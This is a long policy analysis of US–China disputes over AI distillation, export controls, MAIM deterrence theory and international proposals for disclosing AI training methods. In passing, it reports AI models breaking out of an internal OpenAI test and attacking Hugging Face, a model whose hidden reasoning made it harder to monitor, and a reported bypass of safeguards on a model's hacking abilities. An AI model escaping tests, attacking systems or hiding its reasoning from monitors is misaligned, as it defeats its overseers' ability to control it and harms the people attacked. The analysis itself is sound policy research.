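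However, the court let the authors' claims about the pirated copies proceed, and Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to a proposed settlement of $1.5 billion. The Chinese analysts cite the case as evidence of hypocrisy, but it also partly supports a narrower American complaint. The court considered how a company obtains its material separately from what the company learns from it. By that reasoning, a Chinese developer could be free to train on a model's answers and still be liable for getting them through fraudulent accounts.

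Another of Fudan University's examples, which it treats as a case of Americans distilling a Chinese model, is less convincing. In March 2026, the American company Anysphere launched Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor, and at first did not mention that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Outside developers discovered this from an internal model name. But Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 openly, so Anysphere could train it further without collecting its answers through false accounts. Anysphere can fairly be criticised for poor disclosure, but its conduct was quite different from what Anthropic alleges.

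### Is Washington doing too much or too little?

The Fudan analysts think the United States has turned a technical practice into a security issue to protect its companies. Training a leading model costs billions of dollars, and American companies earn less from that investment if competitors can get similar abilities for much less money. This commercial motive is plausible, but it doesn't show that the companies' allegations are false. The analysts do not rebut the specific allegation that Chinese developers used thousands of fraudulent accounts.

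Uren has the opposite complaint, that the American response was too weak. He compares the measures in the memo with those that failed to stop two decades of Chinese intellectual-property theft. He expects them to make some difference, but thinks Chinese labs will work hard to get around them because the technology is so valuable. He wanted stronger chip controls as well, and suspected that the White House had left them out of the memo so as not to upset Trump's meeting with Xi in May. (Washington did tighten its chip restrictions in November.)

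Despite the two sides' political differences, the Fudan analysts also doubt that a crackdown would hold China back for long. They expect it to raise training costs at first and create a shortage of high-quality synthetic data (training material written by models), and then push Chinese developers to innovate faster. This forecast is hard to reconcile with their argument that Washington greatly exaggerates the importance of distillation, because a crackdown could cause such a shortage only if Chinese developers rely on American models for much of their training data.

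## When have governments chosen not to escalate?

Governments have held back several times in disputes over AI, but rarely for reasons related to a method. The best-documented case is the US government's delay in blacklisting DeepSeek. Officials reportedly feared a quarrel with Beijing, and they had approved the blacklisting before Washington's 2026 campaign against distillation began.

A government shows restraint over a method if it sees a foreign capability gain that it cannot fully explain and chooses not to use a harsher response available to it. The reason for inaction matters because officials may have missed the gain or never considered a response.

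| Case | Was there an unexplained gain? | Was a harsher option available? | Did the government leave it unused? | Best-supported reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US response to DeepSeek-R1, early 2025 | Partly | Yes | Yes against DeepSeek, but chip controls tightened in April | None documented |
| US listings and sanctions, 2026 | Officials blamed distillation | Yes | Apparently | Fear of escalation during a trade truce |
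| China's threatened countermeasures, 2026 | No | Yes | Apparently | Washington did not take the step China had warned against |
| Foreign reactions to OpenAI's mathematics, 2026 | Yes | Yes for China, doubtful for the EU | Yes, in public | None documented |
| US chip restrictions, November 2026 | No | Yes | No | Does not apply |

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the presidency. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day because investors thought AI might need fewer chips than they had expected, and the US government took notice.

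DeepSeek had published its training method, but American officials still wondered how a company with restricted access to chips had done so well at such a low reported cost. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Howard Lutnick, the nominee for commerce secretary, told senators he did not believe the company had done everything above board. Trump called DeepSeek's R1 model a "wake-up call" for American industry and said cheaper methods could be good.

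The Commerce Department did not put DeepSeek on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. In April, however, the government began to require licences for exports to China of Nvidia's H20 chip, which the company had designed to stay within the earlier limits. It cited the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. The administration relented in July, and Lutnick linked that decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets.

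Any restraint after R1 lasted less than three months, except towards DeepSeek itself. No official explained it, and it may not have been deliberate, since the administration was a week old when the markets fell and the Senate did not confirm Lutnick until February 18. Weak evidence may also have mattered, since nobody had publicly proved the distillation claim. Trade priorities explain the July reversal well, but they don't explain why the government did not act in January.

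Some other governments acted faster. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app within ten days of R1's release, and Australia and Taiwan soon barred it from government devices. They were worried about what happened to users' data, and they already had rules for that.

### The blacklisting that stalled

Later in 2025, a US interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. The administration then held off for fear of raising tensions with Beijing, according to a June 2026 Reuters report cited in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

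Russia's state news agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社) summarised the same report in *美国暂缓将DeepSeek及百余家公司列入贸易黑名单* (2026). It wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs export controls, had been trying since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese organisations because he feared escalation. At least 75 of those awaiting listing worked on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025, which an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington called the longest gap in more than a decade.

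The account of Kessler's motive rests on unnamed sources, but anyone can check the gap in listings, and other decisions from the period fit the same policy. In November 2025, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended for a year a rule that extended export controls to the affiliates of listed companies (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2025). Two months later, BIS eased its review of some chip exports to China (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

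This was a general trade truce that covered a memory-chip maker as well as an AI developer, and it began before Anthropic and the White House alleged industrial-scale copying. The case against DeepSeek was also broader than copying. According to Stan, a senior State Department official had accused the company of supporting China's military and intelligence operations.

The truce did not stop the Pentagon from enlarging its own list of Chinese companies, as Shi (2026) reported in June in *How will the Pentagon's expanded blacklist of Chinese firms affect Xi's US visit?* Chinese officials objected to the Entity List itself, but experts quoted in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) welcomed the reported delay as "a positive signal".

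### Did the leaders' meetings stop sanctions over distillation?

The US government threatened to punish distillation more often than it actually did so. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States might impose sanctions over Chinese models for "IP theft" (Stanciuc 2026, *US threatens to sanction Chinese AI; Huang pushes back*). By mid-October, the government had still not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou 2026). A month later, Hansen (2026) was still urging such listings in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

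Hansen also wanted Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would punish foreign distillers with export controls and sanctions. It is unclear how far the bill had got. 虎嗅网's *对抗性蒸馏”成新风险，美国拟立法打击AI“薅羊毛* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reported on July 10 that the full House had passed it. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report published later that month, mentioned only a unanimous committee vote. In October, members of both parties backed a milder bill that asks for federal guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

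The truce explains the lack of sanctions better than the meetings between Trump and Xi do, because Commerce had stopped listing Chinese companies months before the first meeting. Still, the timing fits the idea that the meetings held sanctions back. The April memo on distillation, issued a few weeks before the Beijing summit, left out chip controls. Bessent's July threat had not been carried out when Xi visited Washington in September, and the November meeting in Shenzhen also passed without any known sanction over copying. But no public document shows that officials dropped a particular measure for a particular meeting.

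Weak evidence is a plausible alternative explanation for restraint. The administration published no proof when it accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 through distillation, as Khalid (2026) notes in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*. Anthropic restored worldwide access to its Fable 5 model on July 1, and Moonshot released K3 on July 16. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute said this left too little time to collect answers, train on them and release a model of that size.

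The dates are strong evidence against Fable 5 being K3's main source, but they don't rule out that Moonshot used older Claude models, which Anthropic had accused it of distilling months earlier. Senior officials made the accusation despite doubts about the evidence, and none of them cited those doubts as a reason to delay sanctions.

The law better explains the lack of prosecutions. According to 虎嗅网, existing American statutes on computer fraud and trade secrets fit distillation poorly because the suspects are abroad and a company would struggle to prove that particular answers produced a rival's abilities. Critics of the proposed Act, cited by 何, objected that it relied too much on breaches of terms of service, which each company writes and can change at any time. They wanted the Act to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to make the government publish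 a summary of the evidence against anyone it named.

Even without the Act, however, Commerce can list a company that it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. The committee had approved listing DeepSeek on that basis, so the lack of a new law cannot explain why the listing stalled.

Meanwhile, the companies added their own defences. Zhou describes one Anthropic announced in October, called "preserved thinking", which stops users from editing the record of a conversation to draw out the model's reasoning. If such defences work, they reduce the pressure for sanctions, and they don't require the government to prove anything.

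### China's threatened countermeasures

China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate at least twice. On July 27 it promised "all necessary measures" if Washington went ahead with investigations and sanctions, according to Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). It argued that the accusations weren't credible because Chinese and American models had come out so close together.

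China issued its September warning in response to a joint advisory on distillation from several US agencies, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry said China would respond if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies "under the pretext of targeting distillation". The ministry also said it was willing to hold constructive talks.

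China seems to have taken no countermeasures over distillation by early December. The simplest explanation is that it had no reason to carry out its threat, because the United States issued an advisory and a series of accusations but imposed no sanctions. The threat may even have helped prevent sanctions, since Kessler reportedly feared escalation, although he had feared it since well before September.

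This was ordinary bargaining over trade penalties. China was not responding to an American advance that it could not explain, so the episode does not count as restraint over a method.

### Were the November chip restrictions about copying?

Washington escalated this time even though Trump was about to meet Xi in Shenzhen. On November 16, three days before the meeting, it published a rule restricting Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in other countries. The rule took effect on November 19, the day of the meeting, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

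The rule deals with Chinese companies that cannot buy the best Nvidia chips but may still be able to rent them over the internet from, say, a Malaysian data centre. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that chips will be diverted.

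BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A Chinese company could therefore rent several hundred H100s in one data centre without crossing the threshold. That is more than enough for the small experiments behind many published methods, so the rule mainly restricts very large training runs.

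The BIS rule also does nothing directly about distillation, which requires access to a model rather than to the chips it runs on. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements", and did not mention copying. The rule also formally removed an export control on model weights that the Biden administration had introduced and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. Officials mainly concerned with stolen AI capabilities would have had a reason to keep that control.

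Domestic politics influenced the rule's timing. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. The executive had led Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule a sign that the affair had influenced policy. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help Commerce answer its critics.

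But the policy predated the scandal. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had already reported that officials might show the industry a draft as early as September. In May, BIS had also reminded exporters that they needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.

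The rule's stated grounds and history both point to smuggling and rented computing power, though copying may also have been part of the background. Reuters points out that distillation could undercut the chip curbs, and Anthropic had used its findings on distillation to argue for stricter ones. Some officials may have found this argument persuasive.

Trump's comments on the day are the best on-the-record evidence about the earlier restraint. He suggested that Lutnick might have delayed the restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood "both sides of it". This supports the unnamed officials' account of why Commerce stopped listing companies. The fear looks somewhat exaggerated, since Trump and Xi met as planned three days after the announcement.

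### OpenAI's mathematics

OpenAI's results in mathematics come closest to an unexplained gain. On September 8, 2026, it published a solution to the famous Navier–Stokes problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). Four weeks later it posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Outsiders could check the proofs but could not see how OpenAI had trained the system that wrote them.

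No foreign government is known to have protested, asked OpenAI or Washington for an explanation, or made threats in response. China could at least have protested diplomatically, and it had already used its control over rare-earth exports as leverage in trade disputes. Its warning about distillation came the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement and concerned only the treatment of Chinese companies.

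Governments probably noticed, because the news was reported worldwide. Officials may not have seen a security problem, since a theorem about fluids has no obvious military use, though the general reasoning ability behind it might have one. They may also have put trade first, with Xi about to visit Washington. The EU's AI Office faced a legal obstacle, because the AI Act mostly excludes models still in research.

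None of these governments explained its silence, and nothing public shows that any of them considered a harsher step. The same is true of their silence about recurrent depth in Astra. They may never have decided to hold back in either case, so it may be wrong to call their silence restraint.

### The prediction of sabotage

One well-known theory predicts a much harsher response to a rival's advance. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that no great power would let another gain overwhelming superiority through AI. In their view, sabotaging the rival beforehand would be justified because it could either dominate everyone else or lose control of its system, which might harm everyone.

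Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no government would dare to bid for AI dominance, because each would know how its rivals could respond. A rival might start with espionage, go on to hidden cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then openly attack power supplies, and finally bomb data centres. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To make it more stable, they recommend that states agree on what would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see more of what they are doing.

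So far, the United States and China have threatened each other with sanctions, export controls and unspecified countermeasures, but no government is known to have threatened to sabotage an AI project because of a new method. This doesn't refute the theory, which concerns a bid for dominance, because Beijing may not regard better mathematics or a cheaper model as one. States may also be carrying out espionage and covert sabotage that the public record doesn't show.

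Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, objects that states cannot watch each other's progress well enough for the threat to work. States can use spies and satellites to count data centres and chips, but R1 showed that these counts can be a poor guide to capability. A government might miss a breakthrough, or attack because it wrongly believed a rival had made one.

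A secret method makes this problem worse. Two data centres can look identical from a satellite even if one runs a new method that needs only a third of the usual computation. The rival finds out when the results appear, after the model has been built. In the nuclear case, by contrast, the attack that calls for retaliation is unmistakable. Bombing the data centre would delay further training, but the engineers would still know the method and could use it elsewhere.

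In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts the aim but argues that deterrence needs red lines that both sides can recognise well before the dangerous point. *Superintelligence Strategy* particularly emphasises AI that improves itself with little human help. A firm could move towards that gradually, as its models take over more of its research, without a rival being able to identify the day it crossed the line.

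Supporters of MAIM can answer that AI firms keep secrets badly, so a determined intelligence service would learn of an important method in time. The leak about Astra is some evidence for this, but it also shows how unreliable such a warning can be. Several experts softened their view of the report after Pachocki replied to it, and a foreign government would have had to decide whether to believe him.

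## What have groups of states agreed about methods?

Groups of states have agreed on very little that directly concerns AI methods. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, who coordinate their export controls, can restrict technical knowledge, but they don't appear to have added AI training methods to their control lists. The Council of Europe's AI convention lets each country that joins decide how to deal with most private companies. Two proposals from 2026 would involve more governments, but neither would clearly require a company to describe how it trains its models.

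### Export controls on knowledge

The Wassenaar Arrangement is one of four groups that coordinate controls on goods and technologies with military uses. In *The export control regimes*, Bauer, Brockmann and colleagues describe the groups' agreements as politically binding, meaning each member must enforce them through its own law. Members decide by consensus, so a single objection can keep an item off a group's control list.

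In 2020 the Wassenaar Arrangement had 42 members, including the United States and Russia but not China, according to Arms Control Today's *Wassenaar Nations Set New Export Controls* (2020). A proposal to add an American AI training method to its control list would need Russia's agreement and still would not bind China.

Countries also apply new entries on the Wassenaar control list at different speeds. Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that Israel's law refers to the list "as periodically updated", so additions take effect there at once. In some other countries, nothing changes until the government amends its own list.

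The list covers software and "technology" as well as goods. Technology here means the specific information someone needs to develop, produce or use a listed item, whether in a document or in an engineer's advice. For example, members have long controlled many products with strong encryption, defined partly by the length of the secret key, along with the software and know-how behind them. They largely exempt ordinary consumer products, and the technology controls don't cover basic scientific research or information already in the public domain. Anyone may therefore send a textbook account of an encryption method abroad, even if a product that uses the method needs a licence.

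A similar exemption for published research would greatly weaken a control on AI methods. Researchers had published papers on recurrent depth before OpenAI used it, so an entry on looped models could cover OpenAI's unpublished engineering but not the basic idea. A company could also free a secret method from control by publishing it.

The 2013 entry on "intrusion software" controlled knowledge that many people need for ordinary work. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* describes how Britain and France negotiated the entry after campaigners objected to sales of surveillance tools to repressive governments. It covered tools for creating and operating intrusion software, and the know-how for developing it. But security researchers use much the same know-how to find and repair flaws, and they often work with colleagues in other countries.

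When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the controls in 2015, the technology industry protested. The government then said it would not implement them and would ask the other members to delete the entry, according to the website Learn Export Compliance. The members kept the entry but narrowed the technology controls in December 2017, with exemptions for research on security flaws. The United States did not issue its version until October 2021, eight years after the original agreement.

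Listing AI training methods would probably cause a bigger dispute. The same reinforcement learning technique can improve a medical assistant or a hacking tool, so an entry broad enough to cover its use in hacking tools would also cover its use in medical assistants. It is unclear whether any member has formally proposed such an entry.

### The American control on model weights

The United States tried to control model weights on its own in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains. DeepSeek's V3 used about a thirtieth of that amount, and in any case the rule did not apply to models whose weights anyone could download.

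The threshold did not directly account for methods. As with the EU's computing threshold, a more efficient method could bring an equally capable model below the limit, and the company could then export the weights without this licence.

The rule did mention methods in its security guidelines for data centres, which companies had to follow if they wanted general permission to send large numbers of advanced chips to their foreign data centres. Companies had to place "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" in the highest federal security category, together with model weights, according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). An outside assessor would certify compliance every year. The guidelines also barred people who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services from entering the data centres unescorted.

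These provisions were meant to protect methods from theft. The operator did not have to tell the US government what the techniques were, and the developer could use any technique. The guidelines also expressly allowed the intentional publication of weights, data and code.

Few of the guidelines can have had much effect. In May 2025, days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. It formally removed the control on weights in November 2026.

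In June 2026, the United States used export controls on AI in a way that would also matter for know-how. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two finished models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. Officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5's hacking abilities, not about how Anthropic had trained it. Commerce ended the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

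Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export, known as a "deemed export". If the Commerce Department applied that principle to a training method, an AI company would need licences for some of its own researchers or would have to keep them away from the code. It would be much harder for Anthropic to give up a method its engineers were using to build the next model than to switch off two products for 18 days.

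### How the Council of Europe left companies out

The Council of Europe's convention covers AI systems from design to retirement, which in principle includes how developers train them, but the negotiators removed most of what would have mattered for methods.

*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews with participants, reports that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks. They disagreed most about whether the convention should cover private companies. The Commission wanted companies covered unless a country opted out, while the United States wanted the convention to cover only public bodies unless a country opted in. The Biden administration had limited powers over private AI developers, and Congress had not decided how to regulate them, so American negotiators did not want to promise rules they might be unable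 to deliver. They could accept duties for companies working on behalf of public agencies, which American policy already covered.

The argument brought the January 2024 meeting to a stalemate. Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain joined the United States in threatening not to sign if the convention applied to private companies, according to Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The United States was only an observer and had no vote, but many European governments wanted its signature more than they wanted an ambitious text. Exempting private companies would also have changed little in their own countries, because the EU's AI Act would regulate those companies anyway.

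The American side won, so the convention automatically applies only to public authorities and companies acting for them. A country must also address the risks from other companies' AI, but it can use its own measures instead of applying the convention's obligations. It must state its choice when it ratifies. If the United States ratified, OpenAI might still have no duty under the convention to explain Astra's loops to anyone.

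The companies opposed disclosure obligations, but they realised early that they had little to contest, because the treaty would set out general principles and leave the details to governments. Their attendance fell considerably after the negotiators released a working draft in July 2023.

There was a smaller dispute over research. Campaigners wanted clear obligations from the earliest stage of development, and some asked for mandatory assessments of a system's effects on human rights while it was being designed. Government officials resisted, fearing that such rules would stifle innovation. They argued that the convention should concentrate on the use of AI because that is where people's rights are harmed.

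That is a reasonable position for a human rights treaty, since a biased hiring system harms nobody until an employer uses it. It is much weaker for methods that affect people's control over a model, because a developer chooses a method such as recurrent depth long before any customer sees the product, and a model can do damage before release. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 broke out of an internal OpenAI test, and that one of them was an unreleased research system.

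The convention exempts national security. American officials wanted to include it, partly because a government such as China's would then have to accept limits on its security services before it could join. But EU member states insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, and the Commission had no mandate to include it in the convention. The Americans gave way, so the convention does not cover a training method that an intelligence agency develops for its own use.

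### What the testing institutes share

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI, and in November 2024 they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members include Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and Singapore, but not China.

Members have jointly tested how models perform in different languages and whether AI agents leak sensitive information, assist with fraud or carry out cyberattacks. They mainly wanted to find out whether institutes in different countries get comparable results from the same tests. The tests require access to a finished model but not knowledge of how its developer trained it.

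It is unclear whether members privately share what they learn about training. The Trade Secrets Act limits what the American institute, CAISI, can pass on, so routine sharing seems unlikely. Members could still learn about methods from shared tests. For example, Britain's institute estimated how hard a maths problem Astra could solve without writing out its reasoning. If several institutes ran that test on every leading model, they could spot a sudden jump in hidden reasoning and ask the developer about it without first exchanging secrets.

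### How did allies respond to the April cable?

It is also unclear how allied governments responded to the American cable on distillation. Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes the instruction to American diplomats but not the conversations that followed. Governments usually keep such conversations private, so allies may have given unpublished answers. The early restrictions on DeepSeek in Italy, Australia and Taiwan came more than a year before the cable, so they were not a response to it.

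Allies sometimes make joint accusations about Chinese conduct. Uren describes an advisory that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from other countries published on April 23, the day before the cable, about Chinese hackers' use of hijacked home routers and other devices to hide their activity. Cybersecurity agencies can look for hijacked devices in their own countries. The evidence of distillation is mostly on American companies' servers, so an ally would have to take much more of the case on trust. If several allies signed a detailed advisory on distillation, that would be good evidence that the American diplomats had persuaded them.

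### "Pacing the Frontier"

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter of July 28, 2026 from AI company employees who know the companies' methods, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. It did not ask for a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to wanted the option later, with a third party to support it.

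Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures a day later, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By one estimate, the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the request.

The letter contains no disclosure duty, and the signatories did not specify what they would reveal or to whom. A government could hardly pace AI development without knowing something about what happens inside the companies. One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, speaking for himself in a separate statement, called for stronger domestic transparency about frontier training and internal deployment so that the public and policymakers could make informed decisions. A law based on that idea could cover methods that a company uses only internally,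 which the EU's documentation rules mostly miss. Wolfe did not say how much technical detail companies should give.

Another OpenAI signatory, Geoff Penington, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wished they were harder. He also warned that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust problems. Competitors who agree among themselves not to use a profitable method may be breaking competition law, which is one reason for them to want a government involved.

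Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the letter for understating the danger and for vague phrases such as "strengthen oversight". Mowshowitz agreed that parts of it were deliberately ambiguous, but thought this had attracted more signatures. The ambiguity makes it hard to tell from the letter what the signatories would accept in a particular case. Pachocki, Joshua Achiam and Neel Nanda all signed the letter, and five weeks later they disagreed in public about how much Astra's hidden reasoning mattered.

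### The Manchester Compact

Britain's proposal goes further on disclosure but still lacks detail. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The G20 is a forum of major economies that includes the United States and China.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be "open about what they know" and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public learn about the risks. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The fourth covers beneficial uses of AI and keeping it away from bad actors.

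The second guardrail is about risks, so a developer could probably satisfy it without explaining a method. OpenAI already reported in its system card for Astra that the model had become harder to monitor. Under a stricter reading, developers would have to be open about what they know by also saying what they think caused such a change, which might mean describing the method to a regulator.

The first guardrail could restrict methods more directly. If people must be able to tell when a model is going wrong, a developer might have to give up a method that hides most of the model's reasoning, unless it had another reliable way to monitor the model. But the guardrail doesn't define how much monitoring is enough. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December, and these may settle whether the compact would cover methods.

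Britain is also asking other countries to accept safeguards that it has not yet put into its own law. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI bill, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. Seeking agreement first makes some sense, because a British law alone would do little about competition between American and Chinese developers. But a domestic law would let Britain test how much developers can disclose without losing their secrets, and could give other governments a working example.

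Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the compact needs both the United States and China. Incident reporting is probably the easiest part for them to accept, because they agreed in September to set up a channel for it. Greater openness about training will be harder to agree on while the US government accuses Chinese developers of copying American models.

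## Why is it hard to agree on a method before it spreads?

Governments negotiate slowly, and a useful method may reach rival firms before officials have arranged a meeting about it. Suppose one firm has a new method, and each of five rivals has a 10% chance of reproducing it in any given month. (These numbers are invented, since nobody has good measurements of how fast secret methods spread.) Each rival has a 90% chance of failing in the first month, so the chance that all five fail is:

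0.9^5 ≈ 0.59

Over six months, all five rivals have to fail six times, which makes 30 failures in a row:

0.9^30 ≈ 0.04

The first firm therefore has a 59% chance of still being the only one with its method after one month, about 35% after two months and 4% after six. Two months is roughly the gap between the US-Chinese announcement of an AI dialogue and the dialogue's planned next round.

The calculation assumes that the rivals' chances are independent, but real firms read the same papers, hire from one another and hear the same leaks. In an extreme case, all five rivals might depend on a single leak that has a 10% chance of happening each month. The chance that nobody has the method after six months is then 53%, but when the leak comes, all five firms learn the method at once. Negotiators would have more time on average, but less warning before all the rivals had the method.

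The monthly chance also wouldn't stay fixed, because rivals search harder once they know something works. The result depends heavily on the 10% figure. If each rival had a 2% chance a month, the first firm would still have a 55% chance of being the only one with the method after half a year.

While only one company has the method, a government that wants to restrict it has to deal only with that company. Once the method spreads, the government needs the cooperation of several companies in different countries, any of which could make the restriction fail. But the first company's government has the least reason to negotiate early, while the company still has its advantage, and other governments can't ask for limits on a method they haven't heard of.

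Proposing an agreement is also risky. If American officials suggested a joint ban to Beijing, they would have to describe the method, or at least reveal that it was worth looking for. Even that hint could lead others to search for it, as OpenAI's release of o1 may have done.

### How quickly must cheating come to light?

Two governments that agree in time are still tempted to cheat. In a simple example, each can allow its firms to use a method or forbid it. A government that adopts the method alone gets a benefit of 5 a month (T, for temptation). If both hold back, each gets 3 (R, for restraint). If both adopt, each gets 1 (P), perhaps because neither gains an advantage and both have models that are harder to monitor. Each government values a benefit next month at 90% of the same benefit today, so the monthly discount factor, d, is 0.9.

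Suppose one state cheats and the other finds out after k months. The agreement then ends and both adopt the method. Until it is caught, the cheating state gets 2 a month more than under the agreement (T − R). Afterwards it gets 2 a month less (R − P), indefinitely. But it cares less about these losses because they come later.

With these discounts, the months after discovery carry a share d^k of the total weight of all months, and the months before it carry the rest. Cheating fails to pay when the later losses, weighted in this way, are at least as large as the early gains:

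(R − P) × d^k ≥ (T − R) × (1 − d^k)

Collecting the terms in d^k on one side gives a simpler condition:

d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

Here the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 about 0.48, the agreement holds if cheating is discovered within six months but not if it takes seven. Keeping the agreement is worth a total of 30 to each state, while cheating is worth 28.7 if it lasts six months and 30.9 if it lasts seven.

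The six-month limit depends heavily on the invented numbers. If the states were more patient, with d at 0.98, they could tolerate a delay of 34 months. If adopting the method alone were worth 9 a month instead of 5, they would have to detect cheating within two months. An agreement is therefore hardest to keep for the most powerful methods, which are also the ones governments would most want to discuss.

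The condition also assumes that a firm that cheats loses its whole advantage once it is caught, which seems too optimistic for a training method. The firm would still have its trained model and engineers with months of practice. If this head start were worth an extra 1 a month after discovery, detection would have to come within three months. OpenAI must have been working with recurrent depth for some time before the leak about Astra.

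### What inspectors might learn

Detecting a violation within a few months could require inspections, which states often refuse. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model of two states, one of which might secretly arm. That state must be open enough that the other would probably catch it cheating, or it will be tempted to cheat. But if it is too open, the other state may learn so much about its weaknesses that it would rather attack, or win an arms race, than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions, and the two states keep arming even though a deal would leave both better off.

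Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is always possible when inspections reveal nothing else of military value, however strong the temptation to cheat. The states can agree to enough inspection that cheating has no realistic chance of success. On this view, distrust prevents an agreement only when inspectors might also discover something worth exploiting.

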